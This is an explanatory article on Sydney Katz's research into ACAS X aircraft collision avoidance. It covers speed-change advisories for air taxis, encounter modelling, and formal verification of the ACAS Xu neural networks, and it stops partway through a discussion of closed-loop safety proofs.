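# Sydney Katz's work on ACAS Xu and learned aircraft collision avoidance

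## How ACAS X works and which parts Sydney Katz has studied

Sydney Katz is an aerospace researcher who studies how to design and test systems that make safety-critical decisions. Several of her papers concern ACAS X, a family of airborne collision avoidance systems. Each system tracks nearby aircraft and, in about the last minute before a possible mid-air collision, advises a manoeuvre such as a climb or a turn. It is the last layer of protection, after airspace design, flight planning, air traffic control and the pilot's own lookout. The aircraft carrying the system is called the ownship, and the aircraft it must avoid is called the intruder.

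Katz earned her doctorate in aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford University and has worked at NASA and at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where much of ACAS X originated. According to *Valgo*, a profile by the start-up investor Y Combinator, she is now co-founder and chief technology officer of Valgo, a company that simulates robots and autonomous vehicles to estimate losses for their insurers. Stanford's course listing, *Sydney Michelle Katz*, shows her teaching the validation of safety-critical systems in winter 2025–26, and an undated Stanford staff page, *Our People*, still lists her as a postdoctoral scholar. The Katz on the 2017 paper about Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, is Guy Katz, not Sydney Katz.

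Her works on collision avoidance and validation include:

- 2019: with two co-authors, how to model the flight paths of air taxis before any radar data on them exist.
- 2021: how high the collision risk of a neural network controller can be, as a proved upper bound. The controller imitates VerticalCAS, an open-source system that loosely follows the vertical logic of ACAS X.
- 2022: Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, ask whether telling an aircraft to speed up or slow down can replace a climb or a turn.
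- 2025: Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, review how engineers design such systems and how regulators come to accept them.
- 2026: Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook from MIT Press, set out general methods for finding failures in autonomous systems and estimating how likely they are.

### The rules of TCAS

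ACAS X is the successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 led the United States to require TCAS on large aircraft.

TCAS is a rule-based system that extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and issues an alert if the time to closest approach and the expected miss distance are both small. To pick a manoeuvre, it first projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each with a five-second delay for the pilot to respond, and chooses the direction that leaves more vertical separation. It then projects several advisories in that direction and selects the mildest one that gives enough separation. The 2025 review by Katz and colleagues cites simulations in which TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both carry it and both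 crews follow its advisories.

TCAS is difficult to change. It has many further rules for sensor noise, slow pilots and reversals of an earlier advisory, and changing one can shift the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) recall in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that version 7.1 contained only a few changes but took nearly six years. TCAS also assumes that the other aircraft has a transponder and that the aircraft carrying it can climb quickly, which excludes many drones and light aircraft. It also alerts too often. Rosenkrans (2014) writes in *ACAS X*, an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, that more than 80 percent of TCAS alerts concern aircraft that are safely and intentionally separated.

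Another weakness of TCAS is that it relies on a single predicted future. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, it told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The crew told to climb descended instead, as an air traffic controller had instructed, and the aircraft collided. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, argue that reversing the other crew's advisory in time would have prevented the accident. Engineers later patched TCAS to handle only that specific case.

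### How ACAS X computes its table

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on a replacement in 2009. The engineers of ACAS X write a model of how aircraft move and set a penalty for each undesirable event, instead of writing rules for when to climb. A computer then works out the best advisory for every situation and stores the results in a table.

The model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which represents step-by-step decisions where the next state depends, with some randomness, only on the current state and action. For vertical advisories, the state has five variables: the relative altitude, the vertical rates of the two aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until horizontal separation is lost, written τ. Using τ keeps the table small. Because a climb does not change the horizontal geometry, the designers can reduce that geometry to a single countdown.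 For turn advisories, the state instead includes range, bearing, relative heading and the two speeds, and τ represents the vertical situation.

The actions are the advisories, including no advisory. Transitions between states are random, mainly because the intruder's vertical acceleration and the pilot's response time are uncertain. The model represents the acceleration as bell-curve noise around zero, and the response time as a fixed chance at each step that the pilot begins to respond.

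ACAS X also assigns a large penalty to a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. It assigns small penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. Without these small penalties, the system would alert constantly, which would be safe in theory but useless to pilots. Rosenkrans reports example weights from an FAA contractor: −1 for an NMAC, −0.01 for an alert and +0.0001 for "clear of conflict". With these weights, an alert is worth issuing only if it lowers the chance of an NMAC by more than about one percentage point.

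The Bellman equation turns all this into a number for each pair of state and advisory. In the notation of the 2022 study by Katz and colleagues it is, apart from a superscript:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward for issuing advisory a in state s and then making the best choice at every later step. R is the immediate reward (a penalty with a minus sign), T is the probability of moving to state s′, and γ is the discount factor for future rewards. The sum runs over all next states s′ and the maximum over all next advisories a′.

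Each value in the equation depends on later ones, so the computer starts at the end of the countdown, τ = 0, where the values are known because the aircraft either are in an NMAC or are not. It then fills in the states one step earlier, and so on back to the start of the encounter. This is value iteration, a form of dynamic programming. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the computation, which does not require listing the possible trajectories one by one, took about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

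In a small example of what an entry contains, the intruder is slightly below the ownship and one step remains. The probabilities are all invented, the penalty is 0.01 for the alert and 1 for an NMAC, and γ is 1.

| Advisory | Immediate reward | Chance of an NMAC | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Climb | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Descend | −0.01 | 0.15 | −0.16 |

Climbing is best, so this state is worth −0.03. One step earlier, the aircraft have an even chance of reaching this state or drifting apart to a safer one worth −0.004. Waiting is worth half of −0.03 plus half of −0.004, which is −0.017. If an immediate climb would improve the first outcome to −0.015 and leave the other unchanged, the climb is worth −0.01 − 0.0075 − 0.002 = −0.0195. Waiting is better because the alert turns out to be unnecessary half the time.

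The same pattern appears in the simplified policies that Katz and colleagues plot in their review. When two aircraft are level and at nearly the same altitude, the best choice early on is to issue no advisory until it is clear which will pass above. Issuing no advisory is also best very late, when neither a climb nor a descent can help.

### Looking up an advisory in flight

Onboard sensors never give the exact state, so ACAS X keeps a set of possible states, each with a probability. Once a second, it averages the table's values over these states, weighted by probability, and issues the advisory with the best average. This method is called QMDP.

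To continue the invented example, suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the intruder is slightly below and a 30 percent chance that it is slightly above, where the values for climb and descend are swapped. Climbing now averages 0.7 × −0.03 + 0.3 × −0.16 = −0.069, still better than −0.08 for no advisory. At 60 to 40 it averages −0.082, so the system issues no advisory yet. The average accounts only for uncertainty about the current state, because the values in the table assume exact knowledge of every later state.

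The system handles requirements that do not fit in the table by adding penalties during the flight. One penalty discourages descents near the ground. Another keeps two equipped aircraft from choosing the same direction. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb", and the other aircraft's system then adds a very large penalty to climbing. With several intruders, ACAS X scores each advisory by its worst value across all of them and picks the one with the best score.

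### The versions

Each version has its own tables, for the aircraft it serves.

| Version | Aircraft | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Large crewed aircraft | Vertical, the same set as TCAS |
| ACAS Xu | Unmanned aircraft | Vertical at lower rates, and turns |
| ACAS sXu | Small unmanned aircraft | Vertical at lower rates, and turns |
| ACAS Xr | Rotorcraft and air taxis | Vertical at lower rates, and turns |

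Airliners climb and descend better than they turn, and a vertical manoeuvre keeps them on their route. Drones often climb poorly, so the unmanned versions add turns. ACAS Xo is a companion to Xa for special procedures such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. In 2022, Katz tested a proposal to use speed changes, with Xr in mind.

The standard for Xu, DO-386, appeared in December 2020, according to sUAS News' *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386* (2021). The standard for Xr was still a draft in March 2026, when EUROCAE invited comments on it in *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026). Demand for Xr grew after an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025. According to the 2025 review, TCAS worked as intended in that accident, which suggests that helicopters need their own system. A bill in the US House directs the FAA to get the Xr standard finished, according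 to the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section by Section*.

### Measuring safety

Collisions are too rare to count, so engineers count near mid-air collisions (NMACs), which also means they don't have to model the shape of each aircraft. NMACs are a cautious proxy, since fewer than one in ten is thought to end in a collision. The main safety measure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it, so a lower ratio is safer. The International Civil Aviation Organization asks for a ratio of 0.18 or less when the intruder has no such system and 0.04 or less when it does. Engineers weigh the risk ratio against the alert rate, which is how often the system issues an advisory in a given set of encounters.

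Both figures depend on the encounters. For safety tests, these come from an encounter model, a statistical model of how aircraft move when close to one another. The main US model is based on nine months of radar tracks. One part draws a starting situation and another draws how speeds and headings change from moment to moment, so a computer can generate any number of encounters. No such tracks exist for new kinds of aircraft, so in 2019 Katz and her co-authors used the preferences of experts in place of data.

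With millions of such encounters, Holland and colleagues found a risk ratio of 1.48 percent for an early ACAS Xa and 3.60 percent for TCAS. About half of the remaining NMACs with ACAS X were induced, meaning they would not have happened without the system. Disruptive alerts fell by 28 percent. The overall alert rate fell by 50 percent according to the body of the paper, and by 59 percent according to its abstract. These are the developers' own results, obtained after nine rounds of adjusting the costs in response to earlier simulations, so they may overstate the system's performance a little.

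### How such a system wins approval

Katz and colleagues discuss simulation first in their review. (Several of them worked on ACAS X, and the FAA paid for the review.) Simulation is the only practical way to estimate a very small risk, but if one encounter in a billion ends in an NMAC, a plain random test needs billions of encounters. Engineers can reduce that number by sampling dangerous encounters more often and correcting the estimate afterwards, or they can use a learning algorithm to search for the most likely failures. Neither method guarantees that it has found every failure, and a risk estimate is only as accurate as the encounter model behind it. Formal proof covers every case under stated assumptions, and Katz's 2021 work on a neural network controller uses this approach.

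Flight tests check whether the simulations are realistic. For ACAS Xa, the team flew 279 scripted encounters in two campaigns. The flights provided data for correcting the simulation tools and revealed pilots' objections and several performance problems. They could not establish the collision risk, because the scripts had to keep the aircraft safely apart and so the encounters were not a random sample. Even 279 random encounters without a failure would have shown only, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate was below about 1 percent.

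After that, airline pilots flew with ACAS Xa in ordinary traffic across the United States for nine months. This operational evaluation tested whether the alerts were tolerable in daily use, and it led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking software. It provided little evidence about how well the system prevents collisions, because very few flights come near one.

The results go to committees of RTCA, a US standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, where regulators, manufacturers, airlines and the unions of pilots and controllers must reach a consensus. Others in the field often run their own evaluations. The published standard contains the logic itself, which for ACAS X is code in the programming language Julia. To certify a product, regulators check that the manufacturer's unit meets the standard and that its installation on a given type of aircraft is safe. This catches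 errors in how a unit implements the logic, but any flaw in the logic that the earlier tests missed would be present in every unit that implements it correctly.

Some flaws therefore become apparent only in service. Both TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report whenever they advise a manoeuvre, and the FAA and others collect these reports to look for problems. Developers learned from the TCAS reports where that system alerted needlessly, and used them to tune ACAS X. Regulators had previously approved written rules, but for ACAS X they approved a table of optimised costs. Katz and colleagues expect regulators to need new procedures for systems that contain neural networks.

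## Simulations of speed-change advisories

Early plans for air taxis have them fly pre-approved paths through fixed corridors. Climbing or turning takes an aircraft off its path, which operators want to avoid in busy airspace. Changing speed keeps it on the path, and air taxis can slow down a great deal because they can hover. Some in the industry therefore proposed speed changes as a third kind of advisory for ACAS Xr, the version for rotorcraft and air taxis. Katz and colleagues simulated such advisories in a 2022 study and found that they reduce the risk of collision, but by much less than climbs and turns do, and with many more alerts.

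Eric Mueller, a NASA engineer, and Mykel Kochenderfer, a co-author of the 2022 study, had already tried speed changes on small drones. *Multi-rotor aircraft collision avoidance using partially observable Markov decision processes* (Mueller, 2016), a Stanford dissertation with the same title as their joint paper, extended ACAS X to drones that avoid each other by accelerating horizontally. Mueller compared it with three other methods, the best of which recomputes a short plan at every step. The ACAS X version strayed no further from its planned path than that method and needed less than half the change in velocity, but it kept slightly less separation from the other aircraft. The ACAS X method can therefore handle speed changes, but the model had only two dimensions, so Mueller could not use it to compare them with climbs. Avionics Today (2016) reported that the drone maker DJI had supplied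 aircraft for tests at Stanford.

### The speed logic

Katz and her co-authors computed their speed logic the same way as the other ACAS X tables. They took the state variables from the horizontal logic of ACAS Xu. The actions are to accelerate, decelerate, hold the current speed, or issue no advisory.

Both speed changes are 0.0625g, or about 2 feet per second every second. Manufacturers and pilots on the RTCA committee for collision avoidance advised on this figure, which reflects passenger comfort and what the aircraft can do.

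Such a gentle change is hard to represent in a table because, if the stored speeds are far apart, an acceleration may not move the aircraft from one to the next. The team therefore used 94 values for the ownship's speed, about 2 feet per second apart, but only four for the intruder's. Together, all the variables give almost 16 billion states. The team lengthened the time step from one second to ten to keep the computation feasible. They reported no test with shorter steps, so some of the speed logic's weakness may come from this coarse timing.

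The team then ran the logic on three sets of simulated encounters.

| Set | Aircraft | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | Two fixed-wing aircraft cruising under air traffic control | Risk ratio |
| OpSuit | Two rotorcraft cruising independently | Alert rate |
| Hovering | A hovering rotorcraft and a fixed-wing intruder from any direction | Risk ratio |

The LLCEM set comes from the US radar model. In the OpSuit set, miss distances are spread evenly up to 10,000 feet horizontally and 2,000 feet vertically. If the two distances are independent, only about one encounter in 400 would be an NMAC without an advisory, so most alerts in this set are unnecessary. None of the sets includes air taxis flying in a corridor.

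### Speed changes against climbs and turns

On the LLCEM set, the speed logic alone had a risk ratio 6 to 69 times as high as those of the horizontal and vertical logics. It missed both of the International Civil Aviation Organization's risk-ratio targets, 0.18 and 0.04. On the OpSuit set, it alerted 3 to 4 times as often as the other logics.

The speed logic alerts so often because a gentle speed change takes a long time to move the aircraft far. After t seconds at acceleration a, the aircraft is ½at² from where it would otherwise have been. At 0.0625g, it takes about 22 seconds to shift by 500 feet, the horizontal limit of an NMAC. Doubling the acceleration would only cut this to about 16 seconds. The vertical limit is only 100 feet, which an aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute covers in four seconds. The speed logic therefore has to alert while the intruder is still far away, when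 it is less clear whether the two aircraft will come close.

In some encounters, even an early alert is no use. Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are on course to collide, and a speed change shifts the ownship by a distance s along its path. They then miss each other by roughly

s × v₁ × sin θ / v

where v₁ is the intruder's speed, θ is the angle between the two headings and v is the speed of one aircraft relative to the other. If the paths cross at right angles, sin θ is 1 and the shift produces a real miss. In a head-on encounter, θ is 180 degrees and sin θ is zero, so no shift along the path produces any miss at all. For example, two aircraft 8,000 feet apart and each flying at 200 feet per second will collide in 20 seconds. If one of them brakes at 0.0625g, they collide about one second later. Even if it could stop dead, the other would still fly into it.

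Overtaking has the same problem, because both aircraft are again on one line. The faster aircraft must slow to the other's speed before it catches up. If the ownship is in front, it has to outrun the aircraft behind, and it may not be able to fly that fast.

The hovering encounters show both weaknesses. Against an intruder without a collision avoidance system, the risk ratios were:

| Logic | Risk ratio |
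|---|---|
| Vertical | 0.028 |
| Horizontal | 0.172 |
| Speed | 0.209 |

Turns do poorly here because a hovering aircraft has to be moving before it can turn. The simulation required it to reach 30 knots first, which takes about 25 seconds at the same 0.0625g acceleration. The NMACs that remain with the horizontal logic are spread fairly evenly over all directions of approach. With the speed logic, they cluster where the intruder's heading is the same as the ownship's or opposite to it, as the formula predicts.

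Katz and colleagues also combined the speed logic with the others. The combined system always had a slightly lower risk ratio than either logic alone, but it issued far more alerts.

### Whether pilots follow three kinds of advisory

A crew that receives climb, turn and speed advisories at once may not follow all three. To estimate the effect, the study assumes that the pilot ignores each kind of advisory independently with the same probability q. The pilot then ignores all N kinds with probability qᴺ.

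The authors fix the probability that the pilot ignores every kind of advisory at 10 percent, however many kinds there are. With climbs and turns only, the probability q of ignoring each kind is the square root of 0.1, or 0.316, so the pilot follows each kind with probability 0.684. Adding speed advisories raises q to the cube root of 0.1, or 0.464, and lowers the probability of following each kind to 0.536.

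The table combines these probabilities with the simulated number of NMACs for each response. The last column is a calculation that is not in the study. It assumes that the probability of following each kind of advisory stays at 0.684 after speed advisories are added.

| Advisories the pilot follows | NMACs per million encounters | Chance without speed | Chance with speed | Chance with speed, response kept at 0.684 |
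|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,010 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 3.2% |
| Turn only | 80.8 | 21.6% | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Climb or descent only | 21.4 | 21.6% | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Speed only | 1,320 | – | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Turn and speed | 43.3 | – | 13.3% | 14.8% |
| Climb or descent, and speed | 15.0 | – | 13.3% | 14.8% |
| Turn, and climb or descent | 16.8 | 46.8% | 13.3% | 14.8% |
| All three | 14.1 | – | 15.4% | 32.0% |
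| **Average NMACs per million** | | **331** | **477** | **208** |

Under the study's assumption, adding speed advisories raises the probability of an NMAC by 44 percent, from 3.31 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.77 × 10⁻⁴. The whole increase comes from pilots who follow only the speed advisory. These pilots account for 152 of the 477 NMACs per million, and many of them would have climbed or turned if there had been no speed advisories.

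If the response rate for each kind of advisory stays at 0.684, the probability falls instead, to about 2.08 × 10⁻⁴. A third kind of advisory then gives the pilot one more chance to respond, and the share of pilots who ignore every advisory drops from 10 percent to 3.2 percent. By the same method, adding speed advisories leaves the probability unchanged if the response rate for each kind falls to about 0.61. The result therefore depends on how much a third advisory distracts pilots, which the study derives from its 10 percent assumption rather than from observing pilots.

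The authors conclude that speed advisories could make an aircraft safer if it responds automatically, because extra advisories do not make it less likely to follow the others. With human pilots, they conclude, the benefit may not be worth the extra alerts. Even with a perfect automated response, adding speed changes to climbs and turns only reduces NMACs from 16.8 to 14.1 per million encounters, according to the table.

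### Encounters for aircraft that rarely fly

These results also depend on the simulated encounters. *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer, 2019) used expert judgement to model how air taxis land, because there were no air taxi flights to learn from.

Their model is also an MDP. The simulated aircraft earns a large reward for landing and pays penalties for acceleration, for abrupt changes in acceleration and for speed near the ground. The authors do not know how much weight each of these three penalties should have, so the program shows an expert two sets of landings, computed with different weights, and asks which looks more realistic. The model gives the expert the following probability of preferring set A to set B:

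1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Here R is the average reward of a set under the expert's own weights. The expert usually picks the better set when the difference is clear, and guesses when the two are equally good. After each answer, the program updates the probability of every possible choice of weights and selects a new pair to show. Once it has settled on the weights, it generates varied landings by choosing better actions more often than worse ones.

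In these tests, a computer answered the questions in place of an expert, using weights that the authors had chosen. The method came close to those weights after about 40 questions, which would take an expert roughly 15 minutes. Wrong answers to 10 percent of the questions made little difference. The method still worked with 20 percent wrong, though more slowly, and failed with 30 percent. The tests therefore show that the method can recover an expert's opinion, but not that experts know how air taxis will fly.

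Katz also worked on a model for small drones, which rarely fly beyond their pilot's sight and leave few public records. So in *Representative Small UAS Trajectories for Encounter Modeling* (2020), Weinert, Edwards and colleagues, including Katz, generated flight paths from public maps. For example, drones inspecting railways or power lines follow them. They consider the maps varied enough for the safety standards then in preparation, but not for every encounter. They also assume that the drone and the other aircraft move independently, and they leave out terrain and buildings. The 2022 study took the ownship's flight paths in its OpSuit set from this work, so its alert rates depend partly on these assumptions.

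Running more simulations does not correct an error in the encounter model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a speed logic prevents no NMACs in head-on encounters but 90 percent of them in all others. If the encounter model has 10 percent of the NMACs that would occur without the system as head-on, the estimated risk ratio is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. If the true share is 40 percent, the true ratio is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46. Simulating a billion encounters from this model would only make the estimate of 0.19 more precise.

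### Speed changes and the current state of ACAS Xr

The 2025 review by Katz and colleagues cites both the 2016 and the 2022 work and concludes that speed changes offer limited benefit in the last minute or so before a collision. They may be more useful earlier, for keeping aircraft apart before a collision avoidance system must act. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since a shift of 400 feet after 20 seconds grows to about 3,600 feet after 60. Speed changes do not help two aircraft that meet head-on in the same corridor.

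According to the review, ACAS Xr advises only turns, climbs and descents, not speed changes. Its developers want it mainly because existing systems are poorly suited to helicopters. Rorie (2023) explains that TCAS has blind spots directly above and below the aircraft. These matter little to an airliner but are a severe limitation for a helicopter. ACAS Xu was designed for remote pilots of fixed-wing aircraft, not for crewed helicopters.

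Rorie and Smith (2024) report in *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* that NASA, the manufacturer Sikorsky and the US defence research agency DARPA completed tests of ACAS Xr with two crewed helicopters in October 2023. The avionics company Sagetech ran three further flight tests and passed the results to the RTCA committees. *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level*, a trade article from Autonomy Global, reports that MIT tried several systems in a simulation of the January 2025 collision over Washington, and only ACAS Xr consistently avoided the collision. That is encouraging, but a single accident cannot show how the system performs across all helicopter encounters.

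The public consultation on the draft standard ended on 4 May 2026, according to EUROCAE. In June, the FAA (2026) still listed the standard as in progress, without a document number. After the standard is published, the FAA plans to issue its own equipment requirements and installation guidance, which can take years. The ACAS Xu standard dates from 2020, and the FAA expects to finish the related guidance in June 2028.

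## Why neural networks imitating ACAS Xu became a standard test for verification

The table for ACAS Xu's turn logic takes up hundreds of gigabytes because the state has seven variables: five for the horizontal geometry and speeds, the time τ until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Engineers made the table 180 times smaller by keeping fewer grid points where the values change smoothly, but it still had 120 million states with five advisories each. At four bytes per value, that is 2.4 GB, a lot for certified avionics hardware. In 2016, Julian, Lopez and colleagues, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, replaced the table with a neural network about a thousandth of its size. Such networks then became a standard test for tools that prove properties of neural networks.

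### Compressing the table

A neural network computes its outputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. In these networks the function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the values in the table, so the aircraft only has to store the weights instead of the table.

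The 2016 network takes all seven state variables and outputs a cost for each of the five advisories. These are "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and left or right turns at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest cost. The network's roughly 600,000 weights take up 2.4 MB.

Mean squared error, the usual measure of training error, works badly here because the two best advisories often have almost the same cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the table gives 1.00 for a weak left turn and 1.02 for a weak right turn. A network that outputs 0.97 and 1.05 still chooses left, while one that outputs 1.03 and 0.99 chooses right, yet both have the same squared error. Julian and his co-authors therefore used an asymmetric loss function, which penalizes the network more heavily for overestimating the cost of the best advisory or underestimating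 the cost of any other. With this change, the network reproduced 90 to 94 percent of the table's turn advisories, up from 72 to 74 percent. The network has to estimate costs, rather than name only the best advisory, because ACAS Xu averages them over possible states when sensor measurements are uncertain.

The team then compared the network with the table in 1.5 million simulated encounters, with sensor noise.

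| Logic | Probability of an NMAC | Probability of an alert | Probability of a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ | 55.5% | 0.74% |
| Neural network | 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ | 53.1% | 0.69% |

The network had 18 percent fewer near mid-air collisions than the table it imitates. Julian and colleagues suggest this is because the table uses the nearest grid point, while the network's costs vary smoothly between grid points, so the network sometimes alerts slightly earlier. They caution that their encounters are mostly near misses, so the network may not alert less often in ordinary traffic.

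A later version replaces the single network with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ from 0 to 100 seconds. Each has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, and five outputs. Each network has 13,305 weights and constants, and the whole set has 598,725, about as many as the single network. The set is faster because the aircraft runs only one small network at a time. Verification researchers use these 45 networks, but the simulation results above are for the earlier single network.

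### What Reluplex checks

Simulations test a finite number of inputs, but a network also gives an answer for every input in between. *Reluplex* (Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a tool that can check all of them. Mykel Kochenderfer was a co-author, but Sydney Katz was not.

Reluplex takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and searches the region for a counterexample, an input whose output violates the condition. If it proves that there is none, the condition holds for the entire region.

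The paper defines ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks. Property 3 requires the network to advise a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. It covers every input that meets these conditions:

- The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away.
- Its bearing is within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- Its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, which is within 2.4 degrees of directly opposite.
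- The ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

For all these inputs, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest cost. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applies, in about eight hours total. The other three networks handle cases with at least a minute until the aircraft lose vertical separation and no earlier turn advisory, where not alerting can be reasonable.

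### Why case-splitting is costly

If the set of active ReLU units, those with a positive sum, were fixed, a tool could treat the network as a linear formula and check the property quickly. But each unit can be active or inactive, so 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Guy Katz and his co-authors proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

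A tiny network shows how a tool can avoid most of these combinations. It has one input x between 0 and 2, two units a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 1), and the output y = a − 2b. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.

Since x is never negative, a always equals x and needs no split. The other unit, b, can be active or inactive. Bounding the two units separately is too crude, because a can be as high as 2 and b as low as 0, which would allow y = 2. Splitting on b gives two linear cases:

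- If b is inactive, x is at most 1 and y = x, so y is at most 1.
- If b is active, x is at least 1 and y = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x, so y is again at most 1.

The property holds, and the proof needed two cases instead of four. Reluplex saves work in a similar way on a much larger scale. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, by letting a ReLU's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU function while it searches for a solution. It repairs these mismatches along the way and splits on a unit only after five repairs. It also keeps tightening the bounds on each unit. After splits on about 10 percent of the units, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

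Reluplex's results on the ten properties were mixed. Property 1 limits the cost of "clear of conflict" to 1,500 when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours and timed out on four. It disproved property 8 by finding an input where the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

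Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but the team later judged their behaviour acceptable. The property requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst choice when the intruder is distant and slow. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may continue to advise a turn that is no longer needed. A property can therefore fail because the requirement was wrong. Successful proofs also have a small weakness, because Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic and Guy Katz and colleagues do not guarantee that rounding errors never affect a result.

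### How the benchmark spread

Guy Katz and his co-authors published their code and experiments, so other researchers could run the same tests. The networks had a real purpose and came with ready-made properties that took from seconds to days to check. In their 2025 review, Sydney Katz and colleagues call this work a catalyst for research on neural network verification.

The networks also have only five inputs, which makes them easier to verify. A tool can cut the input region into smaller boxes, and in each box fewer units can switch between active and inactive. Halving the range of every input gives 32 boxes, compared with 2³⁰⁷² for a small colour image with 3,072 inputs.

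In 2021, Christopher Strong, Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and Mykel Kochenderfer presented ZoPE, a tool that finds the highest or lowest value of a function of a network's outputs. ZoPE bounds the outputs over a box of inputs with a zonotope, a shape with parallel opposite sides that takes little computation to pass through each layer. It then splits the boxes that could still contain the value it is looking for and discards the rest. Property 1 suits this method because checking it means finding out whether the highest score for "clear of conflict" exceeds 1,500. On that property, ZoPE was about 25 times as fast as several leading verification tools of the time. It was also about 85 times as fast as a standard optimization method on a set of linear problems.

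Researchers have compared verification tools every year since 2020 at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Its ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 questions, which cover properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report the results with a time limit of 116 seconds per question.

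| Tool | Questions solved, of 186 |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 |
| NeuralSAT | 186 |
| nnenum | 186 |
| PyRAT | 185 |
| CORA | 183 |
| SobolBox | 161 |
| NNV | 110 |

The three tools with full marks found that the property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47. The best tools in the whole competition compute bounds quickly on graphics processors and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose, much as in the example with two units.

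The benchmark therefore no longer separates the leading tools. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, who proposed another benchmark in 2025, argue that many established ones are now too easy or too hard. Their program rewrites networks, including those for ACAS Xu, into equivalent ones that are harder to verify. The best tool solved 78 percent of the resulting problems. The competition also includes an image network with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

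*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes the ACAS Xu networks, and the fastest tools needed only a second or two for many of the questions. The networks are also used for teaching. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example for the 2026 release of MATLAB, covers all of the competition's properties for these networks.

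### Why these properties do not prove safety

All ten properties are open-loop, meaning that each concerns a single decision, not how the aircraft then moves. Bak and Tran (2022) object in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that such properties cannot show that the aircraft avoid each other.

Property 3 illustrates the problem. The proof establishes that the network advises a turn, but the two aircraft are already at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a turn at 3 degrees per second moves the ownship only about 20 feet sideways. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, an NMAC follows whichever way the ownship turns.

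A closed-loop proof has to cover the whole encounter. Each advisory changes the ownship's heading, which changes the next inputs. It also determines which of the 45 networks runs next. An encounter can last more than two minutes, with a new decision every second.

In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer gave an early closed-loop proof for HorizontalCAS, a simpler system. They divided the possible situations into 74 million cells and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach from each one. Their method can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and slow pilot responses. According to Bak and Tran, however, the proof took 227 hours of processor time and covered only one pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder. Clavière and colleagues extended a related method to the ACAS Xu networks in 2020, but only for particular scenarios with small sets of starting positions.

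Bak and Tran set out to cover every starting position and speed in the range for which the networks were trained. They made assumptions that favour the system:

- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
- The ownship also keeps a constant speed, and it follows each advisory immediately and exactly.
- The sensors are perfect.

A real system must cope with much worse, so it should at least be safe under these conditions.

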